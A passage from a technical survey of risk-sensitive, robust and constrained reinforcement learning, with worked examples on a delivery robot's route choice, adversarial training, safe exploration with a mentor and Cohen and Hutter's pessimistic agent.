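Recent work has mostly gone back to tracking the total. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) solves a dynamic program over states that include the accumulated cost, for a family of risk measures. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) studies a learner that acts in the original process and tracks one extra number, the remaining budget. Its regret is close to the lowest possible. The shortfall is known only at the end of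 a run, so the learner gets little feedback along the way. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) addresses this with a different Bellman operator.

Another option is to apply CVaR separately at every step, which restores an ordinary Bellman equation. However, Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the result an inaccurate approximation of CVaR that is hard to interpret. EVaR is easier to handle than CVaR in that the designer can solve the entropic problem for a range of values of θ and keep the best result. Hau and colleagues prove in *RASR* that this comes as close to the optimum as desired.

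### Changing the learning rule

Some methods start from Q-learning and adjust it until it becomes cautious. Malfaz and Salichs (2011), in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, keep two tables, one updated by ordinary Q-learning and one by a rule equivalent to Heger's. If an action's worst value is at or below a chosen threshold, its score is

d · Q(s, a) + (1 − d) · Q̂(s, a)

Otherwise its score is the ordinary Q-value. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The "daring factor" d lies between 0 and 1. For a single delivery, the fast route scores higher than the slow one only if d exceeds about 0.973. The designer can change d at any time without retraining, because neither table depends on it.

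Malfaz and Salichs tested the rule on an agent in a text-based game that has to manage its hunger, thirst and weakness. An elixir removes all three needs 95% of the time and poisons the agent the other 5%. After the agent had learned for 45,000 steps, they lowered d in stages over another 30,000. At d = 1 the agent chose the elixir when it was hungry or thirsty, but at low values of d it stopped drinking the elixir and was no longer poisoned. They report a single run, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how reliably.

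The blended score has a flaw in longer processes, because the two tables are based on different later actions. Suppose the robot can accept a guaranteed return of 7 or go to the fork between the two routes. The fork's ordinary value is 8.9, based on taking the fast route, and its worst-case value is 6, based on taking the slow one. With d = 0.5 and no threshold, the blend is 7.45, so the robot goes to the fork. There the fast route scores about −46 and the slow route 6, so the robot takes the slow route and gets 6 instead of 7.

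Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm of 2002 needs only one table. It reweights the temporal-difference error, the gap between Q-learning's latest sample and the current entry:

z = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Their rule multiplies z by 1 − k if it is positive and by 1 + k if it is negative, then updates the entry as usual. With k between 0 and 1, disappointments count for more than pleasant surprises. The entry settles where the weighted errors balance. For the fast route this is the value Q that solves

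(1 − k) · 0.99 · (10 − Q) = (1 + k) · 0.01 · (Q + 100)

The solution is 8.9 at k = 0, 6.8 at k = 0.5, −7.7 at k = 0.9 and −63 at k = 0.99. The slow route is better once k exceeds about 0.58. As k approaches 1, the value approaches the worst outcome.

Adding the same amount to every sample raises the balance point by that amount, and raising some samples never lowers the balance point. The usual contraction argument therefore shows that, for any k strictly between −1 and 1, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution and a stationary policy is optimal under this criterion. But the equation adjusts for risk separately at each step, so its solution doesn't describe the distribution of the total return.

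García and Fernández object that the distorted table no longer shows the true long-term value of an action and may be too pessimistic. Malfaz and Salichs point out that changing k means training again.

### Averaging over models

The same kinds of compromise exist for model uncertainty. Soft-robust methods give each model a probability, usually from Bayesian inference, instead of optimizing for the worst model. The simplest version maximizes the average return over the models.

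Suppose the crash rate on the fast route is 0.5% with probability 90% and 8% with probability 10%. The fast route's average return is 9.45 under the first model and 1.2 under the second. A robust robot takes the slow route, because 1.2 is less than the slow route's 6. The fast route's average over both models is 8.6, so a soft-robust robot takes it. Between these extremes, a designer can apply CVaR to the two averages instead of to individual returns. The slow route is then better when α is below about 0.24.

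If the true model stays fixed across trips, a crash on the first trip raises the probability of the more dangerous model from 10% to 64% and the expected crash rate to 5.3%, so a robot with one delivery left should take the slow route. If the process draws a new model for each trip, a crash doesn't change the expected crash rate for the next trip, and the fast route remains better.

The fixed case is more realistic for most roads but harder to solve. Su notes that maximizing the average return over several fixed models is NP-hard and that the best policy may need to depend on the history. Su's algorithm searches for a policy that does not depend on history. It repeatedly adjusts the weights on the models and improves the policy until it reaches a local maximum, which may not be the best policy overall.

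The *RASR* framework handles chance and model uncertainty together, in the case where the model changes over time. It relies on the fact that the entropic risk of the return equals the entropic risk, taken over models, of the entropic risk within each model. Other common risk measures lack this property. Dynamic programming then works as it does for the entropic risk of a discounted return under a known model, and the optimal policy is deterministic. But the problem is equivalent to an ordinary entropic one with the average model. If a crash rate is either 0.5% or 8%, with an average of 1.25%, the framework treats it as a known rate of 1.25%, so uncertainty about the model does not make the policy more cautious.

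### Best-effort policies

Several policies can have the same robust value and still perform very differently when the true model is better than the worst one. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, propose a rule for choosing among them. Here one policy dominates another if its average return is at least as high under every model in the uncertainty set and higher under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it. The rule is to choose a policy that is both robust-optimal and best-effort, and they prove that one always exists.

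In one small example, the process starts in a state that earns nothing, and two actions may lead to a state that earns rewards. The second action is twice as likely as the first to reach that state in every model except the worst, where neither action ever reaches it. Every policy therefore has a robust value of zero, although always taking the second action is better than any other policy in all the other models.

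The algorithm first finds all the robust-optimal policies, then keeps those with the highest return under the most favorable model. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values change as the model moves between the worst and the best case. The method requires a state-rectangular set of models.

Abate and colleagues tested their method on slippery grids. A robot could make each move in two ways, one with a fixed probability of slipping and the other with a probability anywhere in an interval whose upper end was that fixed value. The two actions are equal in the worst case, and the second is better otherwise. PRISM, a popular program for analyzing MDPs, tended to return whichever action the input file listed first. It chose the better action in 85–90% of states when that action was listed first and in 21–23% when it was listed second. An additional optimization for the best case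 raised this to 100% in every test. It nearly doubled the running time on the smaller grids and added about 11% with 10,000 states. In a separate implementation for state-rectangular sets, the comparison of rates of change also reached 100% and added less than 10% to the running time. Abate and colleagues report how often the better action was chosen, but not how much it increased the return.

A best-effort policy keeps the full robust guarantee, so there is little reason not to use one when ties occur. The rule can't help if the better action's robust value is even slightly lower, and Abate and colleagues name near-ties as the next problem to study. The algorithm also checks the most favorable model first, so if two robust-optimal policies each do better under some models, it may pick the one that does better only under very optimistic assumptions.

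### What each criterion guarantees and how to set it

| Criterion | Guarantee | Solved state by state? | Basis for the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed objective | No possible run falls below the floor | Only with the running total in the state | Largest affordable loss |
| α-value | The return reaches this value with probability above 1 − α | Only with a risk level in the state | Acceptable chance of failure |
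| CVaR | Average over the worst fraction α, or under any model within a factor of 1/α | Only with the running total in the state | Size of the tail, or largest plausible model error |
| Daring factor | None for the policy as a whole | Yes, but the two tables assume different behavior | Trial and error |
| Reweighted errors | For k above 0, the policy's average is at least the table's value | Yes | Trial and error |
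| Soft-robust | Best average over the assumed models | Yes if the model changes at every step | Probabilities of the models |
| Best-effort | The robust guarantee, with no dominated policy | Yes, for state-rectangular sets | Same uncertainty set as before |

Hau, Delage and colleagues found that a decomposition by risk level is valid for value at risk but not for CVaR or EVaR. The value at risk entry relies on this result.

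The methods that work state by state with no extra memory tend to have the parameters that are hardest to interpret. An owner can say how large a loss would be ruinous, but has no obvious reason to choose k = 0.5 over k = 0.6. For entropic risk, θ also depends on the units of reward. If we record rewards in cents instead of dollars, we have to divide θ by 100 to keep the same preferences, whereas α, d and k stay the same.

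The link between CVaR and model error gives a way to choose α from data. After the test with one crash in 100 trips, the upper limit on the crash rate was 5.4 times the estimate. This suggests an α of about 1/5.4, or 0.19, at which the robot takes the slow route. After 10,000 trips the factor is about 1.2, which suggests an α of 0.83 and the fast route. Longer runs need a smaller α because errors multiply across steps. A factor of 1.2 at each of ten steps can make a run about six times as likely as estimated, which requires an α of about 0.16.

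## Learning robust policies with function approximation

Most of the methods so far store a separate value for every state and action in a table. No table can hold every state of a walking robot, because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, usually a neural network, whose parameters the learner adjusts to fit its experience. The formula also gives values for states the learner has never visited, and those values may be wrong.

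Q̂-learning depends on a table, in which one crash permanently lowers one entry without changing the others. In a network, an update for one state also shifts the values of similar states, so later safe trips can raise the value of a dangerous action again. Training also usually minimizes the squared error over small batches of recorded steps, which makes the network fit the average return. On the fast route in the two-route example, the best fit is 8.9. With a crash rate of 1%, nearly three quarters of batches of 32 trips contain no crash.

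Geibel and Wysotzki proposed learning the risk separately, by estimating the probability that a run ends in an error state, such as a helicopter crash. García and Fernández point out that the learner must still visit such states repeatedly to estimate this probability.

### What imperfect values cost

In an ordinary MDP, if an approximate value function is within ε of the optimal one in every state, then always taking the best action according to it gives an expected return within 2γε/(1 − γ) of the best possible. Singh and Yee (1994) proved this bound in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightening a 1987 result by Dimitri Bertsekas. It is the same bound as the one given earlier for robust value iteration.

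The proof starts from the state with the largest loss, L. Under the approximate values, the chosen action is at least as good as the best one. Approximation changes the value of each action by at most γε, so the chosen action is really worse by at most 2γε. From the next state onward the policy loses at most L, which discounting reduces to γL. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

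Heger extended this kind of analysis to the worst-outcome criterion in 1996. The same bound holds for the worst-case return, because errors in next-state values can't change their minimum by more than the largest error. Littman and Szepesvári report that approximately optimal values give approximately optimal policies throughout their family of generalized MDPs.

If the errors are in the Q-values, Singh and Yee's bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ). The repeated deliveries with γ = 0.9 show that it can't be improved under either criterion:

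| Criterion | Fast route, Q-value | Slow route, Q-value | Error that makes them tie | Loss from always taking the wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 89 | 86.1 | 1.45 | 29 |
| Worst outcome | −46 | 60 | 53 | 1,060 |

The loss is exactly 2ε/(1 − γ) in both rows. The worst-outcome choice remains correct with errors about 37 times as large, but the loss from a wrong choice is also about 37 times as large.

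The main difficulty is that ε is the largest error in any state, while training reduces an average error. A network that is off by 100 in one state out of a thousand and exact elsewhere has a root-mean-square error of about 3.2. At γ = 0.9, the first bound limits the loss to 1,800 when ε is correctly set to 100, but using 3.2 instead would give a limit of 57. An error in a state that the policy rarely reaches usually does little harm under the expectation criterion, but that state may determine the whole value under the worst-outcome criterion.

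Computing ε requires knowing the optimal values, so Singh and Yee instead use δ, the largest change that one application of the Bellman operator makes to the approximate values, as in the stopping rule for robust value iteration. The loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800δ at γ = 0.99. For the worst-outcome operator, even calculating δ requires considering every possible next state, and an estimate of δ from recorded data that contain no crash can be far too small.

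Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can lose little discounted return and still fail at the task. At γ = 0.9, a crash with a reward of −100 that happens 50 steps from now lowers the return by only about 0.5, so a policy can be within about 0.5 of optimal and still crash every time.

### Merging states

The simplest form of function approximation is state aggregation, in which similar states share one table entry. Jiang, Wu and Cybenko (1998), in *Minimax-based reinforcement learning with state aggregation*, worked out the convergence theory for Q̂-learning with shared entries. García and Fernández report that Chakravorty and Hyland applied the minimax criterion to an actor-critic method in 2003 and bounded the errors that aggregation causes.

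State aggregation, in which several states share a table entry, works unusually well with the minimum used in Q̂-learning. Suppose the fast route is safe on dry days and has a 5% crash rate on icy days, half of all days are icy, and the table has a single entry for the fast route in both conditions. Under Q̂-learning, that entry falls to −100 after the first crash on ice. The robot then takes the slow route in all weather, which gives up a reward of 4 on every dry day but causes no further crashes. Under ordinary Q-learning, the shared entry settles near 7.25, and the robot takes the fast route even on ice.

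In general, a shared Q̂ entry ends up at the lowest sample from any state in its group, so it is at or below each state's true worst-case value. Underestimating later states can only lower the values of earlier ones, so this bound holds over many steps, and the policy's worst-case value is never below the value in the final table. The guarantee needs the same conditions as before, including high starting values and infinitely many visits to every state and action. A neural network doesn't have this guarantee, because it can overestimate values as well as underestimate them.

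### When fitted values diverge

In robust MDPs, function approximation can prevent the value estimates from converging. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, trace this to a mismatch between the two steps of a common method for evaluating a policy. The method repeatedly applies the Bellman operator to the current values, then finds the closest function that the approximator can represent. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error, but the fitting step only keeps the mean squared error from growing, so the two steps together may make errors larger.

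In an ordinary MDP, value estimates fitted with a linear function converge if the states come from runs of the policy being evaluated, because the Bellman operator then shrinks the mean squared error. With an uncertainty set, the worst-case model and the frequency of each state change as the estimates change, so the estimates can diverge even with a linear function.

Earlier work proved convergence under a strong condition. The set of possible models must contain a reference model, and no other model in the set can make any transition more than 1/γ times as likely as the reference does. Suppose a machine has ten possible faults, one with a 5% chance at each step and the others with 1% each, but nobody knows which is the common one. The set contains the ten models, one for each possible common fault, and their mixtures. Whichever model is the reference, it gives at least one fault a probability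 of at most 1.4%, and another model gives that fault 5%, about 3.6 times as much. The condition allows a ratio of only 1.11 at γ = 0.9, and would hold here only for γ below 0.28, which is too low to be useful for planning ahead.

Li and colleagues avoid this condition by restricting the set's structure. The modeler supplies a finite list of models, such as simulators with different settings, and in each state the adversary picks a mixture of them. Their algorithm evaluates a policy using samples from these models, then improves it with a form of policy iteration. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε², which is the best possible rate. With a linear formula, policy evaluation converges up to the error that the formula makes unavoidable.

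One of their examples is an inventory problem in which customer orders follow a Poisson distribution, with separate simulators for low, normal and peak demand. They suggest that the resulting policy is in some sense robust to every demand rate in the range, but the formal guarantee covers only mixtures of the simulated distributions. If the simulated rates are 10 and 20 orders a day, a Poisson distribution with a rate of 15 is not such a mixture, because an even mixture has the same average but a variance of 40 instead of 15.

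### Robust policy gradients

A policy-gradient method repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. The robust version tries to raise the worst-case return instead. In each round, it finds the worst model for the current policy and takes an ordinary gradient step as if that model were true.

In the earlier example with two fast roads, the adversary can divide four extra percentage points of crash risk between the roads. If the robot takes road A with probability 0.7, the worst model puts all four points on A, and the average return is 5.8. Road B is better under that model, so the gradient step lowers the probability of taking A. Once that probability drops below 0.5, the worst model puts all four points on B, and the next step raises the probability again. With shrinking steps, the policy settles on taking each road with probability 0.5,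 which guarantees an average return of 6.7.

Finding the worst model in every round can be slow. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for it when the uncertainty set limits each deviation from the nominal model by a norm. With an L1 limit of β and state-action rectangularity, the adversary again moves β/2 of the probability from the highest-valued state to the lowest. The shift has the same pattern from every state, and only its size depends on the current state and action, so the worst model is a rank-one perturbation of the nominal one.

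With S states and A actions, one robust gradient update then takes on the order of S²A operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same as an ordinary update. General convex optimization takes about S⁴A operations for state-action rectangular sets and S⁴A³ for state-rectangular ones. With 20 states and 10 actions, these are 400 and 40,000 times as many operations as the robust gradient update takes. In experiments, Kumar and colleagues' updates were about 100 times faster than those of earlier robust methods.

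Like Derman and colleagues' 2021 approach, the formula is fast partly because it allows negative "probabilities", which can make the policy too conservative. The formula can also produce the same policy as the nominal model. If rewards are known and every state and action has the same β, the adversary subtracts the same amount from every Q-value, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. In the two-route example, the formula would lower the slow route's value to account for crashes that cannot happen there. For state-action rectangular sets, the method therefore changes the policy only if the designer gives better-understood actions a smaller β.

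### Training against an adversary

Kumar and colleagues distinguish their method, which solves a robust MDP, from adversarial training, which aims for robustness in practice. Adversarial training replaces the formula for the worst model with a second learner:

1. The designer gives the adversary a way to interfere with the simulator, such as pushing on a robot's feet, and sets a budget for it.
2. The agent practices against the current adversary and improves its policy.
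3. The adversary practices against the current agent, with the agent's losses as its own rewards.
4. The two take turns for many rounds. The designer then removes the adversary and tests the agent under conditions that differ from training.

The adversary's budget can be a hard limit or a penalty for each disturbance. If the budget is too small, the agent learns little about coping with disturbances, but if it is too large, the agent may never learn the task, as Tessler's pole-balancing experiment suggested. The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts the methods by whether the adversary controls the transition probabilities, outside forces, or the agent's actions or observations. It also notes that the agent becomes robust only to the kinds of variation the adversary can produce.

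*Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (Morimoto and Atkeson, 2002) presents an early version of the idea that uses optimization instead of two neural networks. It designs a controller for a simulated two-legged robot about 40 centimeters tall and weighing 2 kilograms. Differential dynamic programming improves one planned motion by fitting a quadratic approximation to the values around it, and produces a rule for correcting small deviations. In the minimax version, an adversary applies disturbances at all five joints, including the ankle, and incurs a quadratic penalty for them. Lowering the penalty makes the controller more cautious.

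The experiment compared three controllers under joint friction that was absent from the robot's model. The high friction level was three times the low one. The torque cost is the average squared torque, in hundredths of a squared newton-meter.

| Test | Hand-tuned | Standard optimization | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque cost, no added friction | 7.50 | 3.54 | 3.86 |
| Torque cost, low friction | 8.97 | 5.23 | 5.87 |
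| Steps before falling, high friction | 49 | 24 | over 1,000 |

Without added friction, the minimax controller used 9% more torque by this measure than the standard one, but it was the only controller that kept the robot walking under high friction. The robot fell sooner with the standard controller than with the hand-tuned one, so optimizing for an exact model had made it more fragile.

The minimax controller kept the robot upright, so Morimoto and Atkeson could use it to gather data on the unmodeled friction. They learned a correction to the model and redesigned the controller, which lowered the torque cost under high friction from 17.1 to 11.3. I find this the most persuasive use of the method, because the data collected with a cautious controller later reduced the need for caution.

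In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues applied the approach to neural networks and called it robust adversarial reinforcement learning. Their adversary learned to apply destabilizing forces to simulated robots, and they tested the trained agents with different body masses and friction. Later studies have often used similar tests.

Alternating between two learners doesn't always lead to a robust policy. In the example with two fast roads, suppose each side fully adapts to the other before the next turn. When the robot takes road A, the adversary makes A dangerous. The robot switches to B, the adversary makes B dangerous instead, and the cycle repeats. Whenever training stops, the robot has a policy that guarantees only 4.5, although the slow route guarantees 6 and a coin toss 6.7. Small steps on both sides can help, but there is generally no proof that neural networks will settle at the best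 policy.

### Adding robustness after training

Adversarial training can also make an agent worse at its original task. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) leave training unchanged and add the adversary only when the agent acts. By then, the agent has already learned a model of its environment, a policy and a value function.

Before each action, the agent uses the learned model to simulate several possible plans. After each simulated step, the adversary moves the predicted next state, within a small radius, in the direction that most lowers its learned value. The agent then chooses its action based on the results. Because the value function is unreliable for states unlike those in training, the agent keeps several learned models and stops a simulation early when the models disagree too much.

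Herremans and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots. They changed the torso's mass and the friction for Hopper, the one-legged robot, and the damping and gear ratio for Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target. They trained five agents per task and averaged each agent's return over 20 runs. Returns fell less with the method than for the same agents without it under every change they tested, including two changes at once.

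They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Planning without an adversary gave a substantial part of the benefit on Reacher, but in many other tests the adversary accounted for all of it. Without the check for disagreement between models, the method did worse on Reacher than the original agent. On Hopper, a radius between 0.045 and 0.075 worked well, but performance declined at 0.12.

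The designer can choose the radius after training, which helps when the conditions of use are unknown beforehand. But Herremans and colleagues tuned the radius and the disagreement threshold by hand until they saw no further gain in robustness, so a designer may get somewhat worse results for disturbances nobody has tested. Planning 20 steps ahead on Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds per action, and the main tests used 40 steps. Hopper's simulated controller acts every 0.008 seconds, so the method is much too slow to run such a robot in real time.

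The method has no formal guarantee, as Herremans and colleagues acknowledge. Its adversary chooses the next state to have a low ordinary value, which is calculated as if nothing else will go wrong. Suppose the adversary can push the robot into either of two states. The first is worth 5 whatever happens next. The second is normally worth 8, but a further push there would cause a crash worth −100. The adversary chooses the first state because its ordinary value is lower, so the agent never plans for the crash.

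### What a trained adversary can prove

An adversary that misses the most harmful disturbance makes the agent look safer than it is. The agent's average return against a trained adversary is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case return, which could be far lower. By contrast, the value of a robust MDP is a lower bound on the agent's average return in the true model, provided that the uncertainty set contains that model and the solution is accurate.

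Suppose the fast route's crash rate could be as high as 5%, but the adversary has found only disturbances that raise it to 2%. Training then estimates the fast route's worst case as 7.8, so the robot prefers that route to the slow one, whose value is 6. The fast route's true worst case is 4.5. Training the adversary for longer might reveal this, but an adversary that has stopped improving may be stuck without having found the worst disturbance.

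These experiments show that some trained policies keep working under particular disturbances that defeat or weaken ordinary policies, which is useful evidence for an engineer who expects similar disturbances. This evidence is weaker than a bound even for the conditions tested, because 20 runs without a fall are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fall rate of up to 14%. Testing also can't cover every combination when many conditions vary. Ten physical properties with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, and the most dangerous may be one that neither the designer nor the adversary has tried.

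## What a worst-case guarantee does and does not protect against

A worst-case guarantee applies to a model. It carries over to a real robot only if the reward captures everything that matters, the decision maker observes the state, the support or uncertainty set contains the truth, and the robot carries out the policy as computed.

### How each premise can fail

Suppose the slow route in the two-route example passes a school, where the robot occasionally knocks a child off a bicycle. If the reward covers only the delivery and damage to the robot, the slow route still has a worst-case return of 6, and a robot following Heger's criterion takes that route every time.

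Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reward that differs only rarely from what the designers want can still lead to very bad outcomes. Taking a minimum over outcomes does not protect against such errors. If a faulty sensor always reports a reward of 1,000 at one loading bay, the lowest reward recorded there is also 1,000, so a worst-case planner heads for that bay as readily as any other planner.

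A tank example in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) illustrates the second premise. A controller sets the outflow of a tank for 16 steps while liquid flows in at random. The level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. If the inflow happens to stay at 0.8 and the controller keeps the outflow at 0.55, the level rises by 0.025 per step and reaches the upper limit after 14 steps. A model whose only state is the step number gives this nearly full tank the same chance of overflowing as a half-empty one. Geibel and Wysotzki correct this by adding the past actions to the state.

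The third premise can fail even when the designer has plenty of data. A 95% confidence level covers only sampling error, so an uncertainty set built from 10,000 summer trips may still exclude the crash rate on ice. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* points out that robust MDP methods assume the transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere, but learning them everywhere means visiting the failure states that the robust policy should avoid.

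For the fourth premise, suppose the fast route passes ten cliff edges and the model contains no randomness. In the model, a robot that keeps walking at each edge has a worst-case return of 10. If a worn motor makes the real robot step off each edge with probability 0.001, it falls on about 1% of trips, and the true worst case is −100. The designer can add such slips to the model, but the guarantee then depends on the designer having thought of the right ones.

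### Safety while learning

Even when all four premises hold, most guarantees cover only the finished policy. A learner that finds the worst outcome by sampling must encounter that outcome during training, before the guarantee applies.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a high return here without further assumptions.

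The most common assumption is that the learner can recover from every error, for example because someone resets it after each run. Some theories instead compare the learner with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. A learner trapped where all its remaining actions are equally bad performs perfectly by that standard. Other approaches give the learner prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe, or let it ask for help.

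The survey by Wachi and colleagues records whether each algorithm guarantees safety during training and whether it does so after convergence. Of the 18 online algorithms it lists for limits on expected cost, one guarantees safety during training, another five guarantee it only after convergence, and 12 have neither guarantee. Of the eight algorithms it lists for the stricter requirement that every step be safe, seven have both guarantees. Researchers developed many of these for settings such as planetary exploration, where one error can end the mission.

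Asking for help doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to maximize its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps, which is the product of its chances at each step. Even if each step is 99.9% safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps is only 37%. They prove that, in general, an agent either keeps querying its mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. However, the query rate and the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor can both tend to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

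The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and its average shortfall compared with the mentor tends to zero, though this can be very slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the average shortfall after T steps shrinks as T to the power −1/(2n + 2). With n = 10, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

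### Bounding the chance of harm

The constrained criterion keeps the average return as the objective and limits the probability or expected cost of harm. In Geibel and Wysotzki's version, the designer names a set of error states, such as the temperatures at which a chemical plant may explode. Reaching an error state ends the run. The risk ρ(s) of a policy is the probability that a run from state s ends in an error state, and the problem is to

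maximize the expected return, subject to ρ(s) ≤ ω for every starting state s of interest

where ω is the highest acceptable risk. To compute the risk, they charge a cost of 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total cost is exactly the probability of an error, so the risk is a second value function, and a form of Q-learning can estimate it.

A designer could instead give error states a large negative reward. Geibel and Wysotzki object that this leaves the probability of an error unknown. They also think a return that measures a plant's yield should not include a penalty for an explosion that may kill people.

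Their algorithm scores each action by ξ times its Q-value minus its risk. It starts at ξ = 0, which minimizes risk and shows whether any policy can meet the risk limit ω. It then raises ξ until the risk in some state exceeds ω. If the return and the risk have the same discount factor, this scoring is equivalent to adding a penalty of 1/ξ for an error. The method therefore still uses a penalty, but it searches for the penalty that meets the designer's risk limit.

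The algorithm was tested on a 6-by-6 grid with error states along two edges, one goal near them and another far away. Each goal gives a reward of 1, and 21% of moves go in the wrong direction. All policies have the same worst case, so Heger's criterion can't rank them. Penalizing variance wouldn't help either, because heading for an error state as fast as possible has no more variance than heading for a goal the same way. With the limit on risk set at ω = 0.13, the policy with the highest average reward (0.46) exceeded the limit from two starting squares. The policy with the lowest risk met the limit from every square and averaged 0.442. The algorithm found a third policy that also met the limit everywhere but gave more weight to reward.

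### Why constraints are popular

Recent work on safe reinforcement learning mostly uses constraints, partly because they fit existing methods well. Wachi and colleagues explain that an expected cost has the same form as an expected return, so a weighted sum of the two is the expected return of an ordinary MDP. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the resulting method, in which the learner maximizes reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the policy's cost is above its limit and lowering λ when it is below. For a small MDP with a known model, a single linear program solves the constrained problem exactly.

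In the two-route example, suppose the owner accepts a crash on at most 0.5% of trips. The routes tie when the penalty λ is 290. Below that value the robot always takes the fast route, and above it always the slow one. The best policy that meets the limit is to choose the route by tossing a coin, which gives a crash rate of 0.5% and an average return of 7.45. Without randomizing, the robot has to take the slow route, for a return of 6.

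A limit on expected cost restricts only the average. A limit of one expected unsafe step per run allows one unsafe step on every run, but it also allows 100 unsafe steps on 1% of runs and none on the rest. Wachi and colleagues list stricter constraints, including a limit on the probability of any unsafe step and a cost limit that must hold with probability 1, which works like Coraluppi and Marcus's floor under the worst case. The probability of any unsafe step is hard to limit directly, so researchers sometimes limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This also limits the probability, because the expected number is never smaller, but it can be far too cautious. In the example with 100 unsafe steps, the expected number is 1 but the probability is only 1%.

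Heger's worst-outcome criterion gives a lower bound on the outcome of every possible run without using any probabilities, which a constraint on expected cost cannot do. But when every action could lead to disaster, only a constraint on risk remains useful, because it still distinguishes a small risk from a large one.

A robust MDP guarantees a minimum average return but doesn't limit the chance of harm. If the fast route's crash rate could be as high as 3%, a robot following the robust policy still takes it, even if the owner wanted no more than 2% of trips to end in a crash. An ordinary constraint on the crash rate doesn't allow for model error. After the test with one crash in 100 trips, the estimated rate of 1% meets the owner's 2% limit, although the true rate could be as high as 5.4%.

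The designer can combine the two by requiring the limit to hold under every model in the uncertainty set. The robot would then take the slow route after 100 trips. After 1,000 trips with the same share of crashes, the upper bound on the crash rate is 1.8%, so the robot could take the fast route.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

All these methods require the designer to specify harm in advance, as a reward, a cost or an error state. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter design an agent that should avoid disasters nobody has specified. It plans for the worst case and sometimes lets a mentor act in its place.

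The agent has a countable list of world-models. Each gives probabilities for the next observation and reward based on the whole history, so the environment's states don't have to repeat. Every model starts with a positive probability, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule.

The agent considers its most probable models, taking just enough of them for their total probability to exceed a parameter β, and maximizes its expected return under the worst of these. In the earlier example, the fast route's crash rate is 0.5% with probability 90% and 8% with probability 10%. At β = 0.85 the agent considers only the 0.5% model and takes the fast route, while at β = 0.95 it considers both models and takes the slow route.

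To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and computes what this mentor would earn in this world. The mentor chooses the next action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero. Real rewards are always above some small positive number, so a value of zero can come only from a model that predicts something worse than the agent has ever seen.

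Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring tends to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model, and c times w is its initial probability for a "doomed" copy of that model. The copy makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever.

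The proof works because no evidence can separate the copy from the true model before E happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If the copy's probability is above 1 − β, the agent must be considering it, because the models it leaves out have a total probability below 1 − β. Under the copy, any action that causes E is worth zero. The agent therefore prefers any action with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor.

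This argument fails only if misleading evidence makes the true model look too improbable. By Doob's martingale inequality, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k, which gives the formula above.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The true model must be on the list.
- The doomed copy must be on the list too. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and by requiring that a program can recognize E within similar limits.
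- The agent's action must cause E immediately. For an action that leads to disaster an hour later, the theorem has to treat "taking an action that will probably lead to disaster" as the event, and this may be much harder to compute.

The theorem also protects against only the first occurrence of E. If the mentor causes E once, the agent could then cause it again.

### Objections and replies

The theorem doesn't give the designer a practical way to choose β. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the true model's probability is already high when the agent takes over. At w = 0.9, 1 − β could be as high as about one in 110,000. But the designer doesn't know which model is true, so doesn't know w.

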